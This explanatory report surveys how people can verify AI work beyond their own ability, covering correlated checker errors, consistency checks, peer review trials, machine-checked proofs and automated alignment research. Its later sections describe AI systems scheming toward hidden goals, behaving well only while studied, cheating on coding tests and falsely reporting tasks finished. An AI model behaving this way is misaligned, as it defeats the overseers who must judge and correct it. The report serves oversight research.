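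Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because of correlated blind spots. This is a fair warning against simply counting the models that agree, but extra AI checkers can still add some assurance, as the votes among coding agents' programs did.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one is wrong. A person who can't tell which can still flag the question for closer review.

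Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a version of this that takes little compute. One small model answered questions, and they measured the probability a second model gave to the words of each answer. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a lower probability than a randomly chosen right one. Chance would give 50%.

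On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the second model's surprise scored 73%, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The gain was small on arithmetic problems (62% against 58%). On trivia questions without a source text, the first model's own uncertainty scored higher (78% against 75%). In one pairing on trivia questions with a source text, the second model's surprise scored 42%, which is worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to models that lack the same knowledge or are almost equally accurate.

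On the multiple-choice questions, the second model did not have to be much better than the first. Models of similar size from different families worked well, probably because they had different gaps. On trivia questions that came with a text, a stronger second model helped.

Scores on arithmetic were much higher when the second model solved the problem itself and the researchers compared the two final answers. This method scored 90%, although the second model was also the more accurate one in these pairs. Two solvers who make unrelated mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Agreement on an exact figure is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on "yes" or "no", where two people guessing will agree half the time.

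### Catching a solver in a contradiction

When nobody knows the right answer, a checker can still look for contradictions among the solver's own answers. For example, a team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to reach the final, and someone who knows nothing about the sport can compare the solver's forecasts for the two. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) defines a consistency check as a rule that if some questions are related in a certain way, their correct answers must be related in a certain way too.

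Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, was consistent in its judgements. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who is winning. The program rated 200,000 such positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and for 0.6% of them its rating changed by more than 0.25 when the board was rotated or reflected. In a position from a real game, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move the program had recommended. A beginner could recognise these inconsistencies as errors without being able to judge who was winning.

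Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in other areas where the right answer is unknown or disputed. They asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records worse. In 78 cases, the model switched from refusing bail to granting it. When GPT-4 forecast quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sporting records, its forecasts moved clearly in the wrong direction on 16% of the questions.

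A contradiction between answers proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Wrong answers can also be consistent with one another. If a forecaster gives every event a 50% chance, the chances of it happening and not happening always add up to 100%, even if the forecasts are poor. Accounts that use the wrong exchange rate throughout can still balance. Consistency proves an answer right only if every wrong answer would lead to a contradiction, as in a Sudoku with only one solution.

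Consistency can still be a sign of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to AI forecasters and compared the results with how the events turned out. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a forecaster's answers to pass particular checks, the answers did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Passing a check is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy once somebody has adjusted or trained the solver to pass it.

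These checks can also reveal faults that an ordinary test misses. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but when researchers reworded them in logically related ways, it was consistent across all versions only 60.3% of the time. Every model in the study was less consistent than accurate, but the gap varied, and o4-mini was consistent 96.9% of the time.

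### Reaching the answer by another route

Someone who repeats a calculation in the same way may repeat its mistakes. A different method can catch them, but only if it doesn't rely on whatever was wrong the first time. Suppose an AI system calculates that a dam will withstand the worst flood expected in a century. A second route could differ in several ways:

- **Other people** could redo the calculation. They might notice a slip, but if they use the same rainfall records, an error in the records will affect them too.
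- **Other data**, such as flood marks on old buildings, could expose faulty records.
- **Other tools**, such as a different simulation program, could expose a software bug.
- **Other assumptions** could show whether the answer depends on a doubtful simplification. Engineers might, for example, let water into a scale model instead of relying on the same equations.

Two methods can reach the same answer and both be wrong if something they both depend on contains an error. A checker can therefore list everything both methods depend on before treating their agreement as confirmation. The same applies to separate pieces of evidence that an AI system is safe.

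Superficial differences may not help much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the students' programs and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent shared failures. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages, all written by one person, who could easily have repeated the same misunderstanding in each.

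Writing specifications in different languages can make them less likely to share an error. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), AI models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. For pairs in two deliberately different languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. However, the models still started from the same description of each task and could misread it in the same way.

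Two checks whose accidental failures are independent may still fail together when a solver is looking for a way past both. This happened with the two proof checkers that accepted the same false proof about the Collatz conjecture.

### Planting errors to measure the overlap

Checkers' individual error rates don't reveal whether they share a blind spot. One way to find out is to plant known errors in the work and count how many every checker misses. Suppose someone plants 100 errors and two checkers each miss 20. If their misses are independent, they should have about four in common. With the blind spot from the textbook example, they would have about eleven in common.

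Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using a small set of cases with known answers to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. They warn that if the errors are concentrated in one group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable.

Planted errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. People can plant only the errors they can think of, so a misconception shared by the checkers and the person planting the errors won't be in the sample. In the students' programs, one student used a wrong variable name, which is an obvious error to plant, but the shared faults were mostly subtler misunderstandings of geometry and rounding. If the planted errors are mostly slips like the wrong variable name, checkers may look more independent than they are.

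Rare joint misses are also hard to measure. If three checkers between them catch all 100 planted errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that they jointly miss fewer than about 3% of such errors. The independent checkers in the first example would jointly miss 0.8%, and confirming a rate that low would take about 375 planted errors with no joint misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that where lives depend on extremely low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

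For tasks beyond human ability, people can plant errors to see whether checkers miss the same ones, but only errors they already understand. They can also measure how much the checkers' mistakes overlap on easier tasks and assume the overlap stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for AI checkers, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

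## How much does peer review catch?

In peer review, an editor sends a paper to a few specialists in its field and uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. The reviewers could in principle have done similar work, but they rarely have time to repeat it. In tests with planted errors, reviewers missed most of the serious ones. Some work, including many proofs written by AI, is too long or unfamiliar for reviewers to check fully, so they have to rely on software or on evidence about the author.

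### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. Reviewers did no better when they did not know the authors' names or had to sign their reports.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a course, some received a self-taught package, and the rest had no training. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training had only a slight effect.

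These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had apparently taken part in the 1998 trial recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. The reviewer listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. That review was enough for an editor to reject the paper, but it would have scored three out of eight.

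However, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed fewer errors. The error found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting Schroter and colleagues' papers reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

Journals usually ask several people to review a paper, which helps. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding a given major error, as in the first of these papers, and their misses are independent, all three of a paper's reviewers will miss it 36% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some errors were much harder to spot than others. Reviewers also seem to do poorly at finding errors that researchers didn't plant. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only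 a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference whose reviews Leike cited, has twice tested whether its reviewers agree. In the first test, the chairs of the 2014 conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They describe the test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

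Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test on a larger scale in 2021. They sent 882 papers to two separate committees, whose reviewers did not know about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014. They agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One highlighted 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common.

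Most of this disagreement was probably about how interesting or important the papers were. Only six of the 203 split decisions involved a flaw that somebody considered fatal. The organisers rejected the paper in four of those cases, although one committee of specialists had recommended it. The trial can't show how many flawed papers both committees accepted, because nobody knew in advance which papers were flawed.

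### AI reviewers of scientific papers

AI systems already review papers on a large scale. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that the AI conference AAAI used one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 conference. They asked whether the individual criticisms in such reviews are any good.

The researchers chose 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*, whose human reviews the journals had published. Three models reviewed the same early manuscripts as the human reviewers, and could also open the accompanying code and data and search the web. The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Then 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported.

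| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewers is statistically significant. The comparison may also favour the models, because the researchers told them to give at most their five most significant criticisms. The human reviewers had no limit and made about nine on average, including minor ones. All 82 papers eventually appeared in journals, so the study did not test whether an AI reviewer would let a bad paper through.

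About a quarter of the models' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. The scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and reading source code. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist assessing that review admitted that they do not regularly look at code, because it takes so long. The models' advantage here was that they did slow checks, which people also lack the patience to do when they review programs.

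Many of the models' mistakes came from not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its result. The scientist replied that CERN, the laboratory where the work was done, keeps such material internally and nobody expects authors to release it. The models also overlooked things that were in the papers. Claude criticised a study of air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a correction for it. The models repeated one another's criticisms far more often than people did, so three AI reviewers add less than three human ones.

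The scientists could not fully check every criticism. Their instructions were to mark one as "not correct" if they had "any slight doubt" about it. This rule reduces false approvals, but it also counts a valid criticism as a mistake if the scientist was unsure about it or found it unclear. A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first about correctness 86% of the time. Because both marked most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance alone. They often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong, so the error rates in the table are less certain than they look.

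The models wrote these reviews in December 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. In a follow-up test, however, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the human criticisms that the scientists had fully endorsed, only slightly more than the 38% raised by Claude Opus 4.5.

### Refereeing the Kepler proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more than about 74% of space. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, assembled a panel of twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They held a seminar on the proof and spent about four years checking it.

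The referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but they could not certify it because they could not check all of the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005. The 99% was the referees' impression, since nobody had a collection of similar proofs with known errors on which to measure their error rate.

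These referees were experts in the subject and could have followed any single step, but the proof was too long for them to check in full. Hales responded by organising the formal proof described earlier.

Even then, a reader noticed a small difference between the formal statement and the intended one, as Kallel and El Louadi (2026) recount in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. The statement allows a margin of error that shrinks as the region of space grows. This margin was supposed to be the same for every arrangement of spheres, but the formal version let it depend on the arrangement. Little was lost, because the formal theorem still rules out a denser arrangement, but the software could not detect the difference.

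### Does a proof need readers?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which other people read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use its ideas elsewhere. They thought a long computer-generated proof that a program works did not deserve the same trust, because nobody examines and uses it in this way. Mathematicians were already having a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a computer in 1976. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes that long debate, which was over whether something no human can survey is a proof.

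In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the 1979 argument to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. They object that a machine-checked proof gives its reader one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and no understanding.

One of their examples is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians took about a century of objections and counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers. A kernel can check a proof about the solids a definition includes, but it can't detect that the definition includes the wrong ones.

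The usual reply is that correctness and understanding are different, and that machines are better at establishing correctness. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true needs only a yes or no. Expert readers accepted Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, whereas a formal version could not have passed a sound kernel. Referees gave up on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which a computer later finished checking. De Toffoli and Duede, who are critical of AI proofs, acknowledge that mathematicians' own proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. The standard explanation for why people can still rely on these proofs is that somebody could in principle turn them into formal ones.

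DeMillo and Lipton answer that proof checkers are themselves software that people must trust, and they point to the flaws found in Lean in 2026. They say two checkers failed on the false Collatz proof because of a shared blind spot, but the two flaws were unrelated. Their general worry is reasonable, but human reviewers are much less reliable than these programs.

Kallel and El Louadi agree with parts of both positions. They consider a kernel's guarantee the strongest in mathematics. But they argue, following the philosopher James Fetzer, that no machine can confirm that a formal statement means what people intended. A computer can only compare it with another formal statement of the intended meaning. The same question would arise about that statement, so at some point a person has to judge whether the formal words mean the right thing.

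In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and others soon accepted the result. In August the company published ten more results, each with a machine-checked proof. One was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Within a day a critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample lacked a required property. Others found apparent mistakes in the criticism, and the dispute was still going on four weeks later.

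The formal statement of that result is only 223 lines long, but it contains 22 definitions of its own. A specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean would need several days to judge it. According to the project's records, AI agents had reviewed it.

This case is weaker evidence against machine checking than it first appears. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes the disputed property, defined in the standard way. If they are right, a sound kernel would have rejected the proof had the groups lacked that property. That should have answered the critic, but only people who could read the formal statement could see this. Some of the others asked language models which side was right.

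The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November revived the debate. While the organisations around Lean were certifying the proof, a group of mathematicians published *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on behalf of the Association for Human Mathematics. They wrote that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm it "with full certainty". Full certainty is too strict a standard, since the Kepler referees could not reach it either. The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer, because nobody can explain the proof or respond to questions about it.

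The mathematician Benjamin Friedman took a more moderate view of OpenAI's papers in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for the website Proofs and Prompts. He believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself by studying them. De Toffoli and Duede similarly value proofs because a reader can in principle check one without trusting anybody, but mathematicians constantly rely on theorems they have not checked. A machine check gives them a better reason to trust a theorem than two or three referees' reports, as long as people have examined the statement. People still need to read the work, both to find faults in the definitions and to learn ideas from the proof that might solve other problems.

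### More papers than people can read

The number of papers is also growing faster than the human attention available to review them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026. In early November 2026, its public list for the 2027 conference contained 1,665 submissions. The final number may be lower, because authors still had to send in a video or withdraw. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR also tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

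STOC's committee has 99 members. If three of them read each of the 1,665 papers, each member would read about fifty. Outside reviewers share the work, but they come from the same small field, and many of them are also writing papers.

The committee's main concern is that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. It therefore adopted several experimental rules for 2027:

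- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the names of their authors, who must be human and take responsibility for the work.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but they have to disclose how.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Watching a weak talk for ten minutes is much easier than checking a fifty-page proof. The rule is also a reasonable filter, since authors who understand their proof have probably looked for mistakes in it. But an author can give a clear talk about a wrong proof, and AI can help prepare the slides. Reviewers who apply the rule will also reject some correct results whose authors explain them badly or don't understand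 them.

DeMillo and Lipton propose a harder test for AI companies. A company would choose one result and send somebody to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. Unexpected questions are harder to prepare for than a recorded talk. Nobody could yet pass this test for the Riemann proof, even though there is very strong evidence that the theorem is true.

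### Choosing between experts

A talk gives reviewers evidence about the author rather than the proof. People who can't judge the work at all have to rely entirely on such evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence, and some are more useful than others when the expert is an AI system.

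1. **The experts' arguments.** A novice may not understand the technical reasons, but can notice which expert answers objections and which avoids them. This is weak evidence with AI, because a model can respond fluently to almost any objection, and training can make its wrong arguments more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found. It is more useful when software can confirm the facts, as in the debates with verified quotations.
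2. **Agreement from other experts.** Goldman points out that numbers mean little if the experts did not reach their views independently. A guru's opinion is no more likely to be right because a thousand followers repeat it. The same is true of a thousand copies of one AI model, and models from different companies also share many errors.
3. **Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including qualifications.** Exams and outside evaluations can do this for AI, but only as far as the examiners can recognise good answers. A qualification may also mean less for a model than for a person. Someone who has learned enough statistics to review a physics paper has usually learned the customs of physics too, but the AI reviewers often had not.
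4. **Interests and biases.** A novice can ask who pays an expert. An AI system has no salary, but its developer has commercial interests, and training rewarded some kinds of answer over others. This evidence is useful only if the developer discloses what it rewarded, or if outsiders can test the system for bias.
5. **Track record.** Someone who couldn't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Goldman thought this might be the novice's best evidence, and it is also the most promising kind for AI. A tester can put thousands of questions to the same system, which is impossible with a human expert.

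A track record applies only to the version of the system that produced it, and developers release new versions every few months. It also covers only questions whose answers people eventually learned. An astronomer's predictions can be checked within a few years, but if a system recommends a pension reform, the first results may take forty years to appear.

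## What can be done when there is no proof, no test and no early result?

People can check some answers by waiting to see what happens, even when nobody could have worked them out unaided. A hurricane forecast, for instance, turns out right or wrong within days. If the result would come too late, or a wrong answer could do irreparable harm, somebody has to judge the work itself instead. People face this problem when they decide whether a new AI system is safe to use.

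Nobody can calculate by hand where a hurricane will be in five days, but anyone with a map can later measure how far the storm was from its predicted position. Michael Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's forecasting model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September of the 2026 season, by up to 30% at five days. A coastal town can rely on that record without knowing how the model works.

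A drug takes much longer to check. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a late-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

### What checking by results requires

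Results are good evidence only if somebody recorded the predictions beforehand. Suppose a company tries a thousand forecasting programs, all guessing at random, on ten events that each have an even chance of happening. More likely than not, at least one program will get all ten right, and the company could then publish that program's perfect record. Medical researchers register what a trial will measure before it starts, partly to prevent this kind of selection.

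There must also be enough results. If a new model beats an old one on eight storms out of ten, it may just have been lucky, since a model no better than the old one would win at least eight about one time in eighteen. Forecasters update a hurricane's predicted path several times a day, but forty forecasts of one storm are much weaker evidence than one forecast for each of forty storms, because whatever caused an error one day may still cause errors the next.

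The failures also have to be tolerable. A hurricane centre can run a new model for a whole season while acting only on its old ones. The forecast doesn't change the storm, so the model gets a realistic test and nobody is worse off if it fails. Researchers can't test a drug without giving it to someone, so they start with a few volunteers and small doses.

Finally, the result has to measure what people care about. The distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions is close to what matters for evacuating a town, though the storm's strength matters too. Trials of drugs for scarred lungs often measure how much air patients can breathe out, because finding out whether they live longer would take much more time. A drug could improve breathing without lengthening anyone's life.

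Science uses a slower form of the same check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Because the experts shared the mistake, consulting more of them would not have exposed it. Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually forced physicists to give up the idea. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. It also takes time, and in physics the delay was acceptable because believing in the aether did little harm.

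### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a version of the plan that Leike defended, in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. In their version, each generation of agents helps establish whether the next one is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The research ends with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer puts the new system to work on tasks that include assessing its successor.

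The paper follows Leike in placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can tell whether a picture has a bus in it, even though few could define exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. The paper is about *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what an experiment implies about the safety of a more capable system can be such a task.

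Most of the conditions for checking by results don't hold when researchers judge whether an AI system is safe. A developer can't give a system the power to cause a catastrophe and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models they have deliberately made misaligned, and measurements of a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how well this evidence predicts behaviour in situations they can't try. A long run of good behaviour doesn't prove that a system is safe, because a system that planned to misbehave only once it could succeed would behave well until then.

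Making AI more capable is easier, because researchers can train a model, measure its score on a benchmark, change the training and measure again. An AI system could therefore become very good at improving its successor's abilities while remaining poor at judging its successor's safety.

### Why errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot

Human researchers make systematic mistakes too. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-written alignment research may be harder for reviewers to find, even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage anything:

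- **Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** AI agents may make errors that no human would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent might give the file for a scheming test the name "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
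- **Correlated research.** Agents that share training data, training methods and even the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** AI agents can produce far more research than people, which puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly and makes connections between studies harder to see.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** The solution to aligning a very capable system may rest on concepts that people can't follow, in which case they can't find its errors at all.

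Some of these arguments have experimental support. In Wen and colleagues' study, students approved more wrong programs after training had rewarded a model for passing simple tests, and several studies have found that AI models share errors. The argument about alien mistakes is weaker, because an unfamiliar error can also stand out. A reviewer who reads the list of files will probably notice that name. Bowkis and colleagues raise a subtler possibility, that a model could recognise from small clues in the text that another AI wrote the test.

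The paper also cites figures from the companies' own reports on their models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. It does not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written research compared with human research, so its claim about the future is a prediction, though a plausible one, particularly for tasks where training relied on faulty human judgements.

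### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, roughly the theory that a model learns to imitate many characters and that later training selects one of them. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading at once.

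Relying on a shared theory can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone tests it. Ten papers based on the same theory each report a test that a scheming system passes half the time and any other system always passes. The new system passes all ten. If a scheming system's results on the tests are independent of one another, the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is false, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, and a hundred more tests based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

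It is a mistake to treat these papers as ten independent pieces of evidence, because they share an assumption. The mistake is easy to make, since the assumption may never have been written down and a reviewer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong. Some connections between papers are obvious, as when two use the same technique to study a model's internals. Others may appear suddenly. For instance, many studies might reasonably ignore the possibility that a model can manipulate its own training, and all of them would become unreliable if a new model acquired that ability.

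One response is to base the assessment on a few key papers whose connections people can trace. But if an AI agent picks the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have proposed drawing the connections as a network of probabilities. This helps with the connections they know about.

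### Research that can be tested and research that can't

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* because much alignment research does not require this sort of judgement. He divides research by how people evaluate it.

Some work is judged mainly by whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. They can settle many disagreements with another experiment. Carlsmith also puts mathematics and logic in this group, because formal methods for checking them are strong even without proof software. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, has neither experiments nor formal methods, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Disagreements in these fields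 have lasted much longer than those in the sciences.

Alignment research includes all of these. Researchers trying to reduce how often a model cheats on coding tests have a number to improve. Training a model to deceive and then trying to detect the deception is normal science. Deciding whether a safety plan has considered every important way a system could go wrong is conceptual, at least until somebody finds an experiment that helps answer the question.

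Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to help with conceptual research. AI systems could use questions with known answers to test many ways of helping people judge work, including debate. They could also study how models behave when moved from tasks people can check to tasks people can't, and look for signs of scheming inside models. Better evaluation methods might then let people trust AI systems with conceptual research.

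Even if people never learn to judge conceptual work well, they can also judge the process that produced it. A reader may trust a string theory textbook because professors wrote it and were trying to get it right. Wentworth made a similar point about people who write alignment proposals. We have much less evidence of this kind about AI systems, and Carlsmith expects experiments to supply some of it. A scheming system could distort that evidence by behaving well whenever researchers were studying it, so researchers first need methods for detecting scheming.

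The weak point is the step from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the job split into small tasks and AI systems debating the difficult points. But the plan only needs AI systems that do research as well as the best human experts. Their work would be easier to check than work far beyond human ability, though experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

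Carlsmith also expects companies to invest heavily in evaluation, because they need it to automate biology and other profitable fields. The methods might work for alignment too, but they could arrive too late if AI systems learn to do AI research long before they can do other sciences. Mistakes in those other fields may also be less harmful than mistakes in alignment.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than it first appears. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do many experiments, but point out that experiments also involve judgement. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide what to look for, what situation to put the model in, and how to interpret its response. Each choice is small, but together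 they determine what the experiment shows. More experiments would therefore help, but someone would still have to decide what the combined results mean.

### Splitting the judgement, or asking for something simpler

Dividing a safety assessment into parts still leaves questions that experts can disagree on, such as how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to a much larger one. Bowkis and colleagues think the division is still useful if people judge each part more accurately than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

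Somebody also has to combine the parts into an overall conclusion. This is simple in a proof, where the conclusion follows if every step is right. It is harder in a safety assessment, because each part yields a probability and these probabilities depend on one another, as with the ten papers. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing scalable oversight methods, including debate, don't handle this well.

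Another approach is to ask for work in a form that is easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture what it found. People would have far less to read and fewer connections to trace. To score the new studies, a separate agent would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. But the score would measure only how well the new studies represent the originals, so if the originals all rest on a false theory, the new studies could score perfectly and still rest on it.

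A developer can also ask for a stronger property than it needs if the stronger one is easier to confirm, as Christiano's checker did by asking for a taller pile of sand. A client buying software might insist on a program simple enough for a person to read, even if a more complicated one would be faster. But nobody has yet found a property of capable AI systems that is easy to confirm and guarantees that they are safe.

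### Testing the people instead of the work

If people can't read everything AI systems produce, they can at least be tested on whether they understand the parts they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues proposed such tests, called comprehension audits, in October 2026 in response to a rapid change in how AI companies work. Anthropic had reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

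An audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis:

1. Independent auditors with access to the company's work choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that there is little time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
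4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution until the people responsible have remedied the problem.

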